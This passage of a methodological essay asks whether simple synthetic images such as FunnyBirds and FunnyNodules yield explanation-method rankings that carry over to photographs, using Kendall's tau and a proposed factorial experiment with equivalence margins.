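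Realistic-looking images aren't enough to make a result carry over, either. *External validity is more than skin deep* (1982) argues that the meaning participants give to the situation is what matters in an experiment, and that whether the results generalise is an empirical question. A classifier doesn't understand its situation in this way, but an image's appearance is similarly distinct from the problem it poses. A plain render whose background predicts the class may pose a more realistic problem for an explanation method than a photorealistic render whose background doesn't.

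In neuroscience, the dispute was about which images to use. *In praise of artifice* (Rust and Movshon, 2005) discusses how to study neurons in the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. Researchers had traditionally studied these neurons with bars, points of light and striped patterns. Some had begun to use photographs and films instead, arguing that simple patterns might not reveal important behaviour.

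Rust and Movshon objected that the elements of natural images are correlated in complicated ways. A neuron that responds to a photograph may be responding to an edge or to something that usually accompanies edges. They listed five major additions to the standard model of these neurons, such as adjustments to brightness and contrast, and noted that researchers had discovered all of them with artificial stimuli. They therefore recommended building models with artificial stimuli and testing them on natural ones. If a model fails the test, researchers have to go back to artificial stimuli to find out what is missing.

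Felsen and Dan (2005) made the opposing case in the same issue of the journal, in *A natural approach to studying vision*. They wrote that most ideas about how the senses work come from simple stimuli, and that a growing number of researchers doubt these are enough to understand the tasks an animal faces in real life. Rust and Movshon partly agreed, accepting natural images for exploring poorly understood brain areas, where nobody yet knows which simple stimuli to try.

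A later result complicates the asymmetry argument. *In Praise of Artifice Reloaded* describes a model of human vision that did not correctly reproduce masking, the effect by which one pattern makes another harder to see. Artificial patterns exposed the fault and helped to correct it, and the corrected model was still competitive on a large database of natural images. The paper warns that large collections of natural images can misrepresent such basic effects. If a model can do well on natural images and still fail on simple ones, failure on simple images doesn't reliably predict failure on photographs, but it can reveal a real fault that tests on photographs missed.

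The comparison with neuroscience is limited because Rust and Movshon could show a striped pattern and a photograph to the same neuron, while researchers who compare FunnyBirds with ImageNet normally use two differently trained networks. The network therefore changes along with the images.

Better graphics have also made the choice between control and realism less stark. According to the description of *Artifice versus realism as an experimental methodology*, a Vision Sciences Society symposium at which Movshon spoke, researchers can now control photorealistic images precisely, but most experiments still use very artificial stimuli.

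### Nodules without realistic anatomy

Some researchers still choose abstract images. *FunnyNodules* (Gallée, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) generates grey shapes that loosely resemble lung nodules, the small growths that radiologists examine for signs of cancer. Six adjustable properties, including size, roundness and spikes along the edge, determine a score from 1 to 5. Real scans rarely come with reliable records of such properties because experts have to annotate them by hand.

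Researchers can make the rule behind the score as complicated as they like. In Gallée and colleagues' main version, an oval outline raises the score of a nodule without internal structure and lowers the score of a nodule with it. To test whether networks had learned this rule, Gallée and colleagues changed only the roundness. The networks followed the rule for nodules without internal structure but not for nodules with it.

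Ordinary test accuracy didn't reveal the problem. With 1,800 training images, four of the five networks got at least 99.7% of the test scores right, and the fifth got 95.2%. These figures count an answer as correct even if it is off by one step, which may have hidden some errors. An explanation benchmark that took the intended rule as ground truth would have attributed the networks' mistakes to the explanation methods.

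Gallée and colleagues also know exactly where each property appears in an image. They compared these regions with attention maps from a vision transformer that is meant to explain its predictions through the same properties. In the examples they show, the maps highlighted the nodule's general outline but matched the specific regions poorly.

They hope to learn how networks handle different kinds of rules. The trouble with conditional rules, for example, gives researchers a specific weakness to look for in networks trained on scans. They don't intend the shapes to be medically accurate, and they write that the results don't transfer directly to real scans. Nor do they regard the dataset as a replacement for real data or for studies with doctors.

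### Do rankings carry over to photographs?

Researchers who use a simple benchmark to choose between methods can't rely on the asymmetry argument alone. They also have to assume that the method that does better on simple images does better on photographs. Hesse and colleagues wrote in 2023 that their findings on FunnyBirds "appear to translate well to real data", mainly because several of the findings agreed with earlier work. Their later benchmark allows a detailed comparison of the rankings.

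Kendall's tau is a simple way to do this. It looks at every pair of methods and counts how many pairs are in the same order in both rankings (C) and how many are reversed (D). With n methods and no ties,

τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Kendall's τ is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when they are opposite. Suppose five methods are ranked A, B, C, D, E on plain images and A, C, B, D, E on photographs. Of the ten pairs of methods, nine keep their order and only B and C are reversed, so τ = (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. If A and E had changed places instead, seven pairs would be reversed and τ would be (3 − 7)/10 = −0.4.

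A τ of 0.8 means less with five methods than it would with more. Of the 120 possible orders, one matches the original exactly and four differ by a single swap of neighbours, so a random order would reach 0.8 or more about 4% of the time. τ is also the same whether the swap affects first place or last, and whether or not the two methods had almost the same score in the original ranking.

For the 19 methods that Hesse and colleagues scored on both birds and photographs, Kendall's τ between the two rankings is about 0.45, with a small adjustment for ties. Of the 167 pairs of methods without ties, 121 are in the same order in both rankings and 46 are reversed.

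The ranking on birds would have helped someone shortlist methods for photographs but not choose among them, because the two rankings agree mainly on which methods are good and which are bad. The seven best methods on photographs are among the eight best on birds, and the same two methods come last in both rankings. Within the top seven, however, only 9 pairs of methods keep their order and 11 are reversed. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline, for example, comes first on birds but fifth on photographs.

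The networks and the removed pieces also differ, so not all of the reordering comes from the images. Seeing how much the ranking changes when the images stay the same helps to judge how large the difference is. Hesse and colleagues also published scores for two other tests on ImageNet photographs. One again covered single patches, but used a network that had not been trained on partly covered images. The other was incremental deletion, which removes more and more of the image in order of importance. The table compares the ranking from each test with the one from their main test on photographs.

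| Ranking compared with the main test on photographs | Kendall's tau | Reversed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs, network not trained on covered patches | 0.76 | 20 |
| FunnyBirds | 0.45 | 46 |
| Photographs, incremental deletion | 0.31 | 58 |

Switching from photographs to cartoon birds changed the ranking less than switching to a different kind of deletion test on photographs. So anyone who distrusts results on the cartoon birds because the ranking differs should be just as wary of relying on a single test with photographs.

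Broader conclusions carried over better between the bird images and photographs, with some exceptions. BagNet had the best score in both of Hesse and colleagues' benchmarks, and methods generally did better on VGG16 than on ResNet-50 in both. Averaging over noisy copies with SmoothGrad lowered the scores of Integrated Gradients and Input×Gradient on both kinds. But when these methods used absolute values, SmoothGrad lowered their scores on photographs and raised them on birds. Explanations of the vision transformer were generally worse than those of ResNet-50 on photographs, but on birds, Integrated Gradients, RISE and Grad-CAM all had higher single-deletion scores on the transformer than on ResNet-50.

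In the original paper, Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that their bird dataset doesn't fully represent natural images, and they advise researchers to use it alongside benchmarks on natural images. In a poster for the later benchmark, they explain why both kinds of benchmark are difficult to replace. Researchers use explanation methods to find out how networks work, but they can't evaluate the methods without already knowing how the networks work. Simple images avoid this problem because researchers can change one part of a scene and see what the network does. They can then use photographs to check whether their conclusions hold for the images people care about.

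### An experiment that could settle the dispute

The existing studies change too many things at once to show how realism affects the results of explanation benchmarks. FunnyBirds and SMERF differ in their images, networks, training and scores. Karazija and colleagues varied the texture of objects and backgrounds separately, but they tested methods that discover objects without labels, not explanation methods. Sielemann and colleagues compared random and likely backgrounds for traffic signs, but trained only one network for each condition. A better experiment would use a single task, such as telling the 50 FunnyBirds species apart, and render every bird in six versions.

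| Background | Plain bird | Textured bird |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | The usual simple test | Effect of texture alone |
| Photographs unrelated to the species | Effect of a natural background alone | Both kinds of distractor together |
| Photographs linked to the species | Background as a clue | Closest to ordinary photographs |

The birds, poses, labels and number of images would be the same in all six versions. The two rows with photographs would use the same pictures and differ only in how those pictures are assigned to species. The textures would also be random, so that they don't become clues themselves. Using all six combinations matters because texture and background can interact. A plain grey wing may be easy to see on a plain floor and hard to see in a forest, while a feathered wing may be easy to see in both.

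Plain backgrounds are worth dividing into black and mid-grey ones. If Input×Gradient and Integrated Gradients scored much higher on black than on grey and other methods didn't, part of these two methods' success on black images would come from multiplying the background gradients by zero.

Each network would need its own ground truth. The researchers would remove one bird part at a time, as in FunnyBirds, and also replace the whole background, measuring how much the logit changes each time. The background test is essential in the bottom row of the table, where a network may rely on the forest, in which case a correct explanation should highlight it.

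The researchers would need both single deletion and the share of attribution on the bird, since only the share reflects leakage into the scenery. The possible outcomes for backgrounds unrelated to the species would then have different meanings:

- If neither score changes, Hesse and colleagues are right about this task and a plain background is enough.
- If only the share on the bird falls, both teams' findings can be true, and the choice of score explains much of the disagreement.
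- If both scores fall although replacing the background hardly moves the logit, realistic scenery makes the explanations themselves worse.
- If replacing the background moves the logit a lot, the classifier has changed, and the explanations may be right to look different.

To claim that realism makes no difference, researchers would have to state in advance the largest difference they would ignore, called the equivalence margin. For example, they might choose a margin of 0.03 and train five networks on plain images and five on images with photographic backgrounds, pairing networks that start from the same initial weights. If the score is on average 0.01 lower with photographic backgrounds, with a standard error of 0.01, an ordinary test would find no significant difference. However, the 90% confidence interval would run from −0.031 to 0.011, so the result wouldn't establish equivalence because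 a drop slightly larger than the margin remains possible.

With ten pairs and the same variation, the interval would shrink to between −0.023 and 0.003. It would then lie entirely within the margin, and "largely unaffected" would have a precise meaning. The margin should reflect the smallest difference that would change someone's choice of method. If retraining alone shifts scores by more than that, the margin should stay the same and the experiment needs more runs.

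Each run should be judged separately as a pass or a fail. A method with an average of 0.51 passes a mark of 0.5, but it may have failed in four runs out of ten. Reporting the number of passes on the simple and photorealistic versions of the images would show whether realism makes reliable methods fail or only affects methods that were already close to the mark.

The researchers also need to know how much the ranking of methods varies when a network is retrained on the same images. They could calculate tau between the rankings from pairs of networks trained on the same plain images, and then between the rankings from a network trained on plain images and one trained on photographic images. With five methods, a tau of 0.8 means that two neighbours in the ranking have swapped places. A tau of 0.8 between plain and photographic images suggests that realism changes the ranking if retraining on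 the same images almost always leaves the order intact, but it is no evidence of this if retraining typically causes one swap too.
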